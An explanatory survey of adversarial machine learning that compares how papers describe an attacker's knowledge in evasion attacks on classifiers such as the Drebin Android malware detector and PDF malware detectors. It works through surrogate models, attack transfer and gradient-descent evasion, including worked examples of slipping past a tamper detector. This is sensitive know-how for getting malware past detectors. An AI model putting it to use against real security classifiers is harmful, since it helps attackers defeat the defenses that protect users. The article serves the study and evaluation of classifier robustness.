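# What the attacker knows: training data, features, algorithm, parameters and defense in evasion attacks on classifiers

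## What an attacker can know about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier puts it in the wrong category. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker plants bad examples in the training data. By the early 2000s, spammers were evading mail filters by breaking up suspicious words with punctuation and padding their messages with innocent words. Researchers have since built evasion attacks against other classifiers, including malware detectors and image recognition systems.

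How well an evasion attack works depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier. An attacker who knows everything about it is usually called white-box and one who knows nothing is called black-box, but hardly any real attackers fit either description.

### The parts of a malware detector

Arp and colleagues published Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, in 2014. It is a convenient example because its parts are easy to tell apart. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues rebuilt it for their experiments in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018).

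Drebin's training data are 123,453 apps, 5,560 of them malware. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines. An app counted as malicious if at least two of ten engines flagged it. Feature extraction then turns each app into a long row of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the app asks for permission to write to the contact list, or whether its code contains a particular suspicious system call or web address. Drebin has 545,333 such features, some from the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, and the rest from the app's disassembled code.

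The learning algorithm is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary that separates the two classes with the widest margin. Training produces the parameters: a weight w for every feature, plus one offset b. To judge a new app x, the detector computes a score

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and its output is "malicious" if the score is above zero. Some systems reveal the score itself, others only the label. A classifier may also carry a defense against evasion, such as a step that coarsens the feature values before they reach the model, or a second program that looks for tampered inputs.

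Suppose an attacker has a malicious app that scores +1.5 and knows the classifier's training data, features, algorithm and trained parameters. This is an attack with perfect knowledge. The attacker can read the weights, pick features that the app lacks and that count strongly towards "benign", and add them. Adding three features with a weight of −0.6 each lowers the score to −0.3, and the app passes. The additions must not interfere with what the app is meant to do, but an unused component or code that never runs will often work.

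An attacker who doesn't know the weights of the real classifier, called the target, has to guess them. The standard way is to train a similar SVM, called a surrogate, on the same features extracted from other apps, and work out how to evade it. If an app that evades the surrogate also evades the target, the attack has transferred. This isn't guaranteed, because the two models were trained on different apps and may associate different features with benign apps.

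An attacker with query access can submit inputs to the target and see its outputs before making the final attempt. The attacker can try candidates until one passes, or use the outputs to train a surrogate. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) recommends labeling the surrogate's training examples with the target's outputs, so that the surrogate imitates the target, including its mistakes.

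An attacker who does not know which features the classifier uses may make changes that have no effect on them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field, gives the example of a detector that judges programs by how they behave when they run. Adding code that never executes does not affect this detector, even if it works against one that reads the file.

### Where the two labels break down

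The two-way split between white-box and black-box attacks is still standard, usually with a "grey-box" category in between. *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (2025) gives the typical definitions: a white-box attacker knows the training data, features, architecture, algorithm and parameters, a grey-box attacker knows some of this, and a black-box attacker works "without any prior information". Slides by Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, use the same three categories, although NIST's official taxonomy (2025) is more careful and puts attackers' goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge under separate headings.

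Suciu and colleagues could not place a commercial malware detector in this scheme. The detector's architecture was public, but its training data, collected from customers' machines, were private. Some of its features were known, such as the system calls a program makes, and others were secret, such as a reputation score for the file. "Grey-box" describes an attacker on this system, but it equally describes someone who has the training data and doesn't know the architecture, and the two would have to mount quite different attacks.

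The label "black-box" covers attackers who know different amounts, though people use it as if it were precise. Suciu and colleagues point to two papers from 2016. In one, by Papernot and colleagues, the black-box attacker knew the full feature representation. In the other, by Xu and colleagues, the attacker had only the raw files, before any feature extraction. The first attacker's success rate is therefore of little use for predicting the second's.

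Papers still use "black-box" for attackers who know different things. In *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that watch program behaviour, the black-box attacker has no access to the target's architecture or parameters and relies on a surrogate, but knows that the features are sequences of system calls. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), the black-box attacker also knows the type of features, and can query the deployed detector for a score. *REPLICANT* (2026) has a black-box attacker who learns to evade a surrogate whose training data are distinctly different from the target's. The attacker in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) also builds surrogates and relies on attacks transferring to the target, but holds 10% of the victim's initial training set. This is a reasonable assumption, because samples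 of well-known malware and benign software circulate semi-publicly. Neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes this attacker's knowledge, and "uses a surrogate" doesn't either, because a surrogate can be a close or a rough approximation of the target.

An attacker's knowledge of a classifier can be partial, but Biggio and Roli doubt that it is ever completely absent, because the attacker always knows what the classifier is for. If a network tells animals apart, the attacker can infer that it learned from pictures of animals and that its input features are the pixels. Someone trying to evade a malware detector needs at least a rough idea of which changes to a file could affect its output.

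According to Suciu and colleagues, as of 2018, studies of black-box attacks often tested whether an attack transfers when the surrogate and target use different learning algorithms, but security companies more often hid their features than their algorithms. A vendor therefore might not learn from these studies whether hiding its features makes its classifier harder to evade.

### From spam filters to a list of components

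The structured alternative grew out of work on spam. In the first step, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word in a message. Words that are more common in spam than in legitimate mail raise the total, and innocent words lower it. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the least loss to the spammer, and sends the altered message only if that loss is smaller than the gain from getting through. Finding those changes requires the filter's exact parameters, and Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows all of the other's. They conceded that this is unlikely in practice and that rough guesses are more plausible.

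In the model, the spammer lacks one piece of information and wrongly assumes that the filter's designer has not anticipated the attack. The designer exploits this assumption by building a filter that accounts for the spammer's best move. In later terminology, the spammer is defense-unaware, meaning that a defense is in place and the attacker does not know about it.

A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge "unrealistic" and asked how much an attacker could learn by querying the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit any other message to see whether it passes. The attacker tries to find a message that passes and is as close as possible to the spam they want to send, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

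For filters with yes-or-no features, the procedure starts with the message that passes and moves it back towards the spam. At each step the attacker tries to undo one difference between the two, or to replace two differences with a single new one, and keeps the change if the message still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that for any linear filter this ends with a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. They also proved that determining whether a given feature can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. An attacker can therefore achieve this bound even when much of the model remains unknown.

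Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could work only with a subset that could be guessed: 23,000 English dictionary words in one version and 1,000 words in two others. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker's message came within 17% of the lowest possible cost. Against the naive Bayes filter, the median run took 261,000 queries with the full dictionary and 25,000 with the 1,000 words most common in the training data. These are a lot of messages to send to a test account, but Lowd and Meek had designed the method for ease of proof and expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the domain could succeed with far fewer. The attack failed at the first step in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the other filter.

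The third word list held 1,000 English words chosen at random from the filter's features. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with that list needed a median of 31 changed words and 23,000 queries. An attacker who knew the most common words in the training data needed 34 changed words and 25,000 queries. Knowing those common words therefore gave essentially no advantage, at least to an attacker who could query freely.

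Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, gave the field its first widely used taxonomy of attacks. It has three axes: whether the attacker influences training, whether the attack aims at particular inputs or at any that will do, and whether it lets bad inputs through or makes the system unusable. The attacker's knowledge is not one of the axes, but a separate discussion of secrecy already treats the algorithm, features and training set individually. Barreno and colleagues followed standard security practice in assuming that the learning algorithm is common knowledge. They thought that hiding the features might be realistic for systems with few deployments, and doubted that hiding the training set gains much, since an attacker who understands the problem can guess much of its contents. They also noted that knowing one part can make the others easier to discover.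 An attacker who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes to work out the rest, while one who does not even know what type of boundary the classifier draws may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space. They listed how crucial it is to keep information secret from an adversary as an open problem.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) discussed the attacker's knowledge under its own heading, distinguishing degrees of information about the algorithm, the feature space and the data. Biggio's group at Cagliari turned this into a checklist, which in Biggio and colleagues (2013) has five entries: the training set or part of it, the feature representation, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, and feedback from the classifier. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli,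 2014) presented the same five as a general scheme and remarked that earlier work had discussed such assumptions only qualitatively and case by case. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) tied each entry to a step in building a learning system. The steps are a useful way to remember the entries, because each step produces something an attacker could learn.

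The lists differ on whether an attacker with "perfect knowledge" knows the training set. In the 2013 paper, this attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained model, and the 2014 chapter on support vector machines states that the attacker does not know the training set. The 2017 review includes the training set. The difference probably matters little for evasion, because an attacker who can compute the classifier's score for any input has little further use for its training data. None of the lists has an entry for a defense.

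### Knowledge, goals and capabilities

Biggio and colleagues distinguished an attacker's knowledge from the attacker's goal and capability. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as getting one particular file or any file past the detector, either narrowly or by a wide margin. Capability is what the attacker can change. A spammer writes the text of a message but does not control its route or the information that mail servers add on the way. In a malicious PDF, removing content is not feasible, so the attacker can only add, and one addition may shift several features at once. Knowing about a feature and being able to change it are independent. The author of a malicious program may know that a detector uses a reputation score but have no way to raise it, or may alter a secret feature by accident. In their FAIL model, Suciu and colleagues therefore record the features an attacker can read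 separately from those the attacker can write, and call the second set leverage. Query access is harder to classify because it is an action that gives the attacker knowledge. The Cagliari lists include it under knowledge, while the FAIL model treats the number of queries as a budget.

### Why evaluators vary what the attacker knows

Evaluators grant the attacker perfect knowledge to test the worst case. If a detector still catches most malware from an attacker who can read its weights, then less informed attackers should do no better. *REPLICANT* adds a practical reason to start here, which is that defenders hardening their own model have complete access to it and would naturally test it against the strongest realistic attacker. The result is still an estimate, because the attack may not find the best evasion. The 2013 attack uses gradient descent on the target's score, and Biggio and colleagues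 warn that it can get stuck in a local minimum before it reaches the benign side. A detector may therefore survive such an attack only because the search method was poor.

Assuming a worst-case attacker can also make a classifier look less secure than it would be in practice. Huang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, but warn that a model with an all-knowing attacker may be overly pessimistic. A company that relies on such a model might reject a detector that would have withstood anyone likely to attack it. Testing with a weaker attacker shows only what someone with specific information could do, and the result holds only while the rest stays secret. Biggio and colleagues accept such tests as a complement to the worst case, provided that the designer can justify assuming that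 each piece of withheld information will stay secret.

The last step in their procedure for evaluating a classifier is to repeat the test at different levels of attacker knowledge where necessary. If the same attack is run once with the target's own weights and once with weights estimated from other data, the drop in success measures how much knowing the exact weights helped that attacker against that classifier.

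## Writing attacker knowledge as a list of components

In their review, Biggio and Roli turned the Cagliari checklist into a formula. They write what an attacker knows as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X is the set of features, f is the learning algorithm (including the quantity it minimizes during training) and w is the trained parameters. A hat over an entry means that the attacker has only an approximation of it. For someone attacking Drebin, D̂ could be a few thousand apps from public collections, and ŵ the weights of an SVM trained on those apps. The checklist also had an item for feedback from the classifier, but the formula has no entry for it.

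### The four named settings

Biggio and Roli give names to four versions of θ:

- Perfect knowledge (PK): (D, X, f, w)
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data (LK-SD): (D̂, X, f, ŵ)
- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner (LK-SL): (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ)
- Query-only: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ)

In LK-SD the attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, for example that the target is a linear classifier or a neural network with a certain architecture. They lack the training data, so they train a surrogate on similar data, ideally from the same distribution. The parameters are also written with a hat, because training on different data gives different weights. An LK-SL attacker doesn't know the algorithm either and has to pick one. The query-only attacker has no exact knowledge of any component but can submit inputs and see labels or scores. Biggio and Roli call this setting "zero-knowledge", which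 is confusing because other papers use the term for an attacker who is unaware of a defense.

The name also doesn't quite fit their own point that an attacker always knows something, which is why all four entries have hats instead of being blank. X̂ is the attacker's rough idea of which features matter, and D̂ is what the attacker can infer about the training examples from the classifier's purpose. With both, the attacker can train some kind of surrogate, which supplies f̂ and ŵ. For the black-box attacker in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, X̂ is the knowledge that the detector turns a program into, say, an image or a graph.

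Each of the four entries is either known or approximated, which gives sixteen combinations, most of them unnamed. Some of the unnamed ones are realistic. For example, anyone who downloads a published model whose training data were never released has (D̂, X, f, w). Others rarely occur because the entries depend on each other. An attacker who has the data, features and algorithm of a linear SVM, including its settings, can usually retrain it and get essentially the same w. Retraining a neural network from a different random starting point gives different weights, so the attacker has only ŵ even if they know everything else.

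The abbreviation LK-SL has had two meanings. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017), which Biggio and Roli co-authored, used an earlier version of the notation. In that version, LK-SL is (D, X, f̂, ŵ): the attacker has the real training data, perhaps because the target learned from a public dataset, and lacks only the algorithm and the parameters. In the later review, the LK-SL attacker has only surrogate data. A success rate for "an LK-SL attack" is therefore hard to interpret without checking what the surrogate was trained on.

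Under both versions, an attacker who knows the algorithm but can't easily optimize against it also counts as LK-SL. A random forest, for example, has no gradient to follow, so the attacker may train a neural network on the same task and attack that instead. The hat on f then reflects the attacker's choice of method, and the attacker may know everything about the target.

### An example with two features

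Suppose a target has two features and computes the score

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − c

where c is a constant. A malicious input starts with a score of +4.5, and a negative score evades the classifier. The attacker may change both features, but the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared changes, can be at most 1.

The example is a simple case of Biggio and Roli's general formulation, in which the attacker picks the permitted change that does best on an objective calculated from θ. In their evasion attacks, the objective is the classifier's confidence in a wrong class. They limit the distance between the original and altered inputs and the range of values each feature can take, but the example leaves out the second limit.

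A PK attacker knows that the weights are (3, 4). The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, so the best change of length 1 is (−0.6, −0.8). This lowers the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, from +4.5 to −0.5, so the input evades detection.

An LK-SD attacker trains a surrogate on other data and gets the weights (4, 3). These give x₁ too much weight and x₂ too little, so the attacker makes the change (−0.8, −0.6). The target's score falls by 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8 to −0.3. The attack transfers, but by a smaller margin. If the surrogate also gave the original input +4.5, the attacker expected to reach −0.5. For an input that started at +4.9 on both models, the same change would give −0.1 on the surrogate but +0.1 on the target, so the attack would fail.

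The third attacker sees only x₁, so X is the component written with a hat. They put the whole change into x₁, which lowers the score by 3, to +1.5, and the target still detects the input. An attacker who knew about both features but could change only x₁ would get the same result, so the result alone doesn't show whether the attacker lacked knowledge or capability.

For any linear surrogate on these two features, the target's score falls by 5 times the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's weights and the target's. The angle is about 16 degrees for the surrogate with weights (4, 3), and the attack would have worked at any angle up to about 26 degrees. At 90 degrees the target's score would not change. All of these surrogates have the same symbol, ŵ, so the notation shows which components the attacker has approximated but not how good the approximations are.

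Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), come closer to a graded version. They study attackers who cooperate, and list four factors, all matters of degree, that help an attack on a surrogate transfer to the target: the quality of the attacker's auxiliary data, including any overlap with the training set; how closely the distribution of that data matches the training set's; how similarly the surrogate and target behave; and how similar their architectures are. These factors can also improve over time, since one attacker can use what another has learned. For example, someone searching for an adversarial input by querying the target usually throws away the failed queries, but a second attacker could buy the record of them and train a surrogate on it.

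The apparent value of the attacker's knowledge also depends on the size of the permitted change. The PK attacker needs a change of length 0.9 to bring the score to zero, the surrogate attacker needs about 0.94, and the attacker who sees only x₁ needs 1.5. None of them would evade the classifier at a limit of 0.8 and all of them would at 1.6, so an evaluator who tested only one of these limits would find that knowledge made no difference. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend also repeating a test at increasing attack strengths and plotting the results in a graph, which they call a security evaluation curve.

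They also object to the common assumption that an attacker wants the smallest change that works. In the example, an attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogate's score reached zero would make a change of length 0.9, which leaves the target's score at +0.18. Using the full length of 1 gets the input through. An attacker who doesn't trust the surrogate's weights therefore has good reason to go past its boundary, and a test that stops there will probably understate the risk.

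### A fifth entry for the defense

Biggio and Roli describe the PK attacker as knowing everything about the target, but their vector doesn't include a defense. This omission is harmless for some defenses, such as training the classifier on adversarial inputs, because the hardening is part of f and w, and anyone who knows the weights can take it into account. But a separate program that looks for tampered inputs isn't part of f or w.

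The simplest remedy is to add a fifth entry, m for mitigation:

θ = (D, X, f, w, m)

This extends the original vector. A defense-aware attacker has m, while a defense-unaware attacker has the approximation m̂, which in this case is the assumption that there is no defense. Other attackers fall in between, such as those who know that a detector is in place but have to guess its threshold.

Some recent definitions of a white-box attacker include knowledge of the defense. The white-box attacker in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) knows the architecture, parameters, gradients and defense mechanism. NIST defines white-box attacks broadly enough to include adaptive attacks, which it describes as those where "knowledge of the mitigations applied to the model or the system is explicitly tracked".

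*Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) mentions the defense in its definition of the black-box attacker, not the white-box one. The black-box attacker doesn't know about the model or the presence of any defense, while the white-box attacker knows the architecture, parameters, gradients and training data. It's unclear how to classify an attacker who knows everything about the model but doesn't know there is a detector in front of it. This case doesn't arise in the paper's experiments, because the defense combines nine classifiers through a gating network and the attacks use gradients computed through the whole combination.

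Suppose the designer in the two-feature example adds a detector that flags any input whose x₂ has dropped by more than 0.7. (A real detector wouldn't have the original input to compare with, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) Suppose also that neither the PK attacker nor the surrogate attacker knows about the detector. The PK attacker, who has the right weights, lowers x₂ by 0.8, and the detector flags the input. The surrogate attacker, who has the wrong weights, lowers x₂ by only 0.6 and gets through with a score of −0.3, because a mistake about the importance of x₂ happened to keep the change below the detector's threshold.

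A PK attacker who is also defense-aware lowers x₂ by exactly 0.7 and spends the rest of the permitted length on x₁. The change is about (−0.714, −0.7), since √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.714. The score falls by about 4.94 to −0.44, and the detector does not flag the change. Without the defense, the attacker could have lowered the score by only 0.06 more.

More knowledge of the model hurt the unaware PK attacker because the attack procedure was fixed. Both unaware attackers pushed their model's score as low as it would go, and more accurate weights led to a larger drop in x₂. Extra knowledge can't worsen the best result available to an attacker, who can always ignore it. The PK attacker could have ignored the real weights, trained the same surrogate and made the same change. But an attacker who doesn't know about the detector has no reason to ignore accurate weights, so the procedure they actually run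 may do worse with more knowledge.

This affects how to read PK tests, which Biggio and Roli treat as giving empirical upper bounds on the damage an attack can do. In the example, an evaluator who ran only the unaware PK attack would see the detector stop it and might conclude that the system was safe. But to stop a defense-aware attacker with the same weights and limit, the detector would have to flag drops in x₂ of more than about 0.46. Against a threshold of 0.7, even an attacker who knew only that the detector watches x₂, and kept the drop to 0.5 to be safe, would succeed, reaching −0.10.

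A real defense can also fail because the permitted change is large enough to overcome it. Biggio and Roli describe an object recognition system for the iCub humanoid robot, which had to tell 28 objects apart. One version rejected any image whose deep-network features were too far from those of the training examples. This helped only against small changes, and it caused some extra errors on ordinary images. With larger changes, the features of an altered image became indistinguishable from those of the object the attacker wanted the robot to see, although the image still looked nothing like that object.

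The choice of attack procedure has misled researchers even where no separate defense was involved. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested their own PDF malware detector, a nonlinear SVM, and found that their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio and Roli think the attack was of a kind that works on linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient-descent attack from Biggio's group to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. The 2013 figure was low because the attack was poorly chosen, and more information about the target might not have raised it much.

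### What "grey-box" leaves unknown

The vector also makes it easier to compare definitions of "grey-box". In Biggio and Roli's review, the term covers both LK-SD and LK-SL. In both cases, the attacker knows the features but not the training data or the parameters.

NIST describes grey-box attacks as a range between white-box and black-box, and refers readers to the FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues to classify them. In NIST's examples, the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data. NIST adds that grey-box attackers are often assumed to know the feature representation and to have data distributed like the training data. It considers the assumption about features important in fields such as cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where a separate step extracts the features before training.

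Papers from the past two years define grey-box attacks differently. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, the attacker either knows the architecture but not the parameters, or has access to similar training data but not the exact weights. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) requires only partial knowledge of the architecture or some information about the training process. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that the model misclassifies any input carrying a secret trigger. Its grey-box attacker knows the task and the type of data and can guess the model family, but doesn't know the exact architecture.

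| Definition of "grey-box" | The attacker knows | Unknown or approximated |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli, LK-SD | Features, algorithm | Training data, parameters |
| Biggio and Roli, LK-SL | Features | Training data, algorithm, parameters |
| NIST, first example | Architecture | Parameters |
| NIST, second example | Architecture, parameters | Training data |
| Guo and colleagues | Architecture, or similar training data | Parameters |
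| Foundjem and colleagues | Part of the architecture, or something about training | Everything else, in varying degrees |
| Feng and colleagues | Task, type of data, rough model family | Exact architecture |

No component is unknown in every row. The parameters come closest, but the attacker in NIST's second example has them. In the two-feature example, this attacker would make the same change as the PK attacker and also reach −0.5. The surrogate attacker, who reaches −0.3, is also grey-box by most of these definitions. The looser definitions also include the attacker who sees only x₁ and fails at +1.5. A paper that reports a "grey-box success rate" could be describing any of these three attackers.

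Feng and colleagues' definition omits parameters because a backdoor attacker acts before the target has been trained, when there are no trained parameters to know. Even a white-box attacker in their paper has only the architecture and data from the right distribution. Readers who apply the terms from backdoor attacks to evasion attacks, or vice versa, are therefore likely to misjudge what the attacker had.

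Feng and colleagues also give grey-box and black-box attacks nearly the same formal definition. Their formulas compare the attacker's data and surrogate with the target's. In both settings the surrogate's architecture differs from the target's, so the formulas can differ only in whether the attacker's data come from the same distribution as the target's. They appear to be identical there too, possibly because of a typographical error. In the prose, the black-box attacker doesn't know the task, model or data and has to rely on public surrogates and synthetic data. But the description of the experiments defines the black-box case only by a mismatch in architecture, which is also true of the grey-box case. Against one vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, the version of the attack that mislabels its poisoned examples succeeded 99.9% of the time in the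 white-box setting, 93.5% in the grey-box setting and 92.7% in the black-box setting. It's hard to say which missing component, if any, accounts for the 0.8-point difference between the grey-box and black-box results.

Other papers use "black-box" for attackers who would be grey-box elsewhere. The black-box attacker in *Poison in the Well* (2025), also a backdoor paper, doesn't know the architecture but has part of the real training set, which is arguably more than Feng and colleagues give their grey-box attacker. The paper calls an attacker with neither the architecture nor the data "data-free". In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the black-box attacker can't query the target and doesn't know its architecture or parameters, but knows the features and trains the surrogate on the target's own training data. In the notation,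 this attacker is (D, X, f̂, ŵ), which Muñoz-González and colleagues call LK-SL.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) makes the same complaint about its own field, which studies how to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. The survey says that some research claiming to use a black-box setting is really grey-box, meaning that the attacker can query the model and also has some of its training data. It also points out that an attacker with the whole training set would have nothing left to infer. So perfect knowledge, though a sensible worst case for evasion, is not a useful one for membership inference.

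A second paper with the short title *SoK* (2026), about privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, replaces the labels with a list of six entries: the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the model, the output the model returns, any explanations they can obtain, their auxiliary data and knowledge, and how many queries they can make and whether they can adapt them to earlier answers. The list separates what the attacker knows about the model from what the deployed system reveals, a distinction that θ doesn't make. Some systems explain a decision by returning the gradient of the score, which is how much the score would change with each feature. The black-box label understates what an attacker can learn from such a system, and the white-box label wrongly implies that they can read the parameters. If the target in the two-feature example returned its gradient, a single query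 would give the attacker (3, 4), which is enough to make the same change as the PK attacker.

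## A PDF malware detector attacked through a copy trained on 100 files

PDF files can carry scripts, Flash and whole programs, which makes them a popular way to spread malware. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked several detectors of malicious PDFs, once with perfect knowledge of the target and once through surrogates trained on only 100 files. The method and the permitted changes were the same both times, so the difference in success shows how much the attacker lost by not having the target's training data and parameters.

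### Gradient descent on the score

Let x⁰ be the features of a malicious file and g(x) the target's score, where a negative score means "benign". The attacker looks for the x that

minimizes ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d is a measure of distance, d_max is the largest change allowed, and ĝ is the attacker's estimate of the score. With perfect knowledge ĝ is simply g, and with limited knowledge it is the surrogate's score. Any score below zero would get the file through, but a defender could catch a file that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. The attacker therefore pushes the score as low as the limit allows.

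The search follows the gradient of the score downhill. For a linear classifier the gradient is just the weights and is the same everywhere. For other classifiers it changes from point to point, so the attack proceeds in small steps:

1. Start at x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
3. Move a short, fixed distance in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point is more than d_max away from x⁰, bring it back to the edge of the permitted region.
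5. Repeat from step 2 until a step hardly improves the result.

If the features are whole numbers, as keyword counts are, the attacker moves to the neighboring point that best matches the direction of descent.

This search can go wrong far from the training data. Training fits a classifier's score to the examples and does little to fix it where there are none. Descent can lead into such an empty region, where a surrogate's score may be very low while the target's is still high. An attacker with perfect knowledge can fail there too, by getting stuck on a flat stretch where the score is still positive. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the attacker for staying close to known benign files:

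F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n benign files xᵢ. Each contributes almost 1 if it is very close to x and almost nothing if it is far away, and h sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. The attacker follows the same steps but minimizes F instead of ĝ. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favors points near benign files, and λ = 0 removes the term.

In a demonstration on handwritten digits, an attacker with perfect knowledge altered a 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7. The result barely resembled a 7 without the density term, but looked like a mixture of the two digits when the term was included. However, the density term makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

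### The experiment on PDFs

Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDFs from the Contagio dataset and 500 benign ones from the web. They split the files at random into halves for training and testing, and averaged the results over five such splits. The features were counts, each capped at 100, of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure.

The attacker could only add keywords, by appending a new version of the file with extra objects. The number added, d_max, ranged from 0 to 50. The targets were linear SVMs, neural networks with one hidden layer, and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries. A detector can catch more malware by flagging more files, so Biggio and colleagues fixed every detector's false positive rate at 0.5% of benign files and measured the share of malicious files each missed.

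The attacker with limited knowledge had 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and trained a surrogate on the labels that the target gave them. This attacker still knew the full list of features and the type of algorithm, the setting that Biggio and Roli later called LK-SD, and the files came from the same collection as the target's training data. Surrogates trained on the true labels did about as well as those trained on the target's labels, because the targets had classified almost all of these files correctly.

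With perfect knowledge and no density term, the attack almost always evaded the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords, however strongly Biggio and colleagues had regularized the SVM. Since a linear classifier's gradient is constant, the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, and would have switched to another only when that keyword's count reached the cap of 100. The RBF SVM was harder to evade. The neural networks seemed much more robust, largely because the search failed. Their score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so the descent stopped after a few steps for most malicious files.

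The attacker who used a surrogate trained on 100 files did only slightly worse than the one with perfect knowledge. Biggio and colleagues plotted both results as curves but didn't report a number for the gap.

The density term lowered the attack's success against the linear SVM at both levels of knowledge, because the detour it caused used up some of the additions the attacker could make. Against an RBF SVM it significantly raised the success of the attacker with perfect knowledge, and against the neural networks it helped both attackers even more. The term was added partly because a surrogate is unreliable far from the data. But it also helped attackers who used the target's own score, so at least part of the benefit came from restarting a stalled search. For the neural networks, improving the search apparently helped the attacker more than knowing the target better.

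The attack most often added keywords such as /Linearized, /OpenAction and /Comment, which occur mainly in legitimate PDFs but are easy to insert. For example, an attacker can raise the /Comment count by writing comments into the file. Biggio and colleagues concluded that detecting malicious PDFs from their structure alone may not be feasible. The experiment was small, but they released code and data with their 2014 chapter on support vector machines, and Šrndić and Laskov, two of the 2013 paper's authors, soon used the same attack on PDFrate, a larger detector.

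### Why a rough copy can be enough

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much damage an attack on a surrogate should do to the target. They measure damage by the loss ℓ, which grows as the classifier's output gets more wrong. For a malicious file, raising the loss means lowering the score. If the attacker makes a small change δ, the target's loss rises by approximately

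Δℓ ≈ δ · ∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss. The attacker doesn't know ∇ℓ and uses the surrogate's gradient ∇ℓ̂ instead. If the Euclidean length of the change can be at most ε, the best change for the surrogate has length ε and points along ∇ℓ̂:

δ = ε ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Putting this into the first formula gives

Δℓ ≈ ε (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ̂‖ = ε ‖∇ℓ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The damage is the budget, times the length of the target's gradient, times the cosine of the angle. With perfect knowledge the cosine is 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the possible damage that the attacker keeps by using a surrogate. In the two-feature example it was 0.96, and the target's score fell by 4.8 instead of 5.

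The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. If that direction is 25 degrees away from the target's gradient, the attack still does about 91% of the damage it would do with the target's own gradient, and at 60 degrees it does half.

The PDF experiment limited the number of keywords the attacker could add, rather than the Euclidean length of the change. Against a linear target, errors in the surrogate can matter even less under this kind of limit, because the best attack adds only the keyword with the most negative weight, as long as its count stays below the cap. Suppose the target gives /Linearized a weight of −0.9 and /Comment a weight of −0.5, while the surrogate has −0.6 and −0.5. /Linearized has the most negative weight in both models, so adding it ten times lowers the target's score by 9, the same as with perfect knowledge. If the surrogate's weight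 for /Linearized were −0.4, the attacker would add /Comment instead and lower the score by only 5. A sample of 100 files is probably enough to find a keyword that is common in benign PDFs and rare in malicious ones, even if it gives poor estimates of most other weights.

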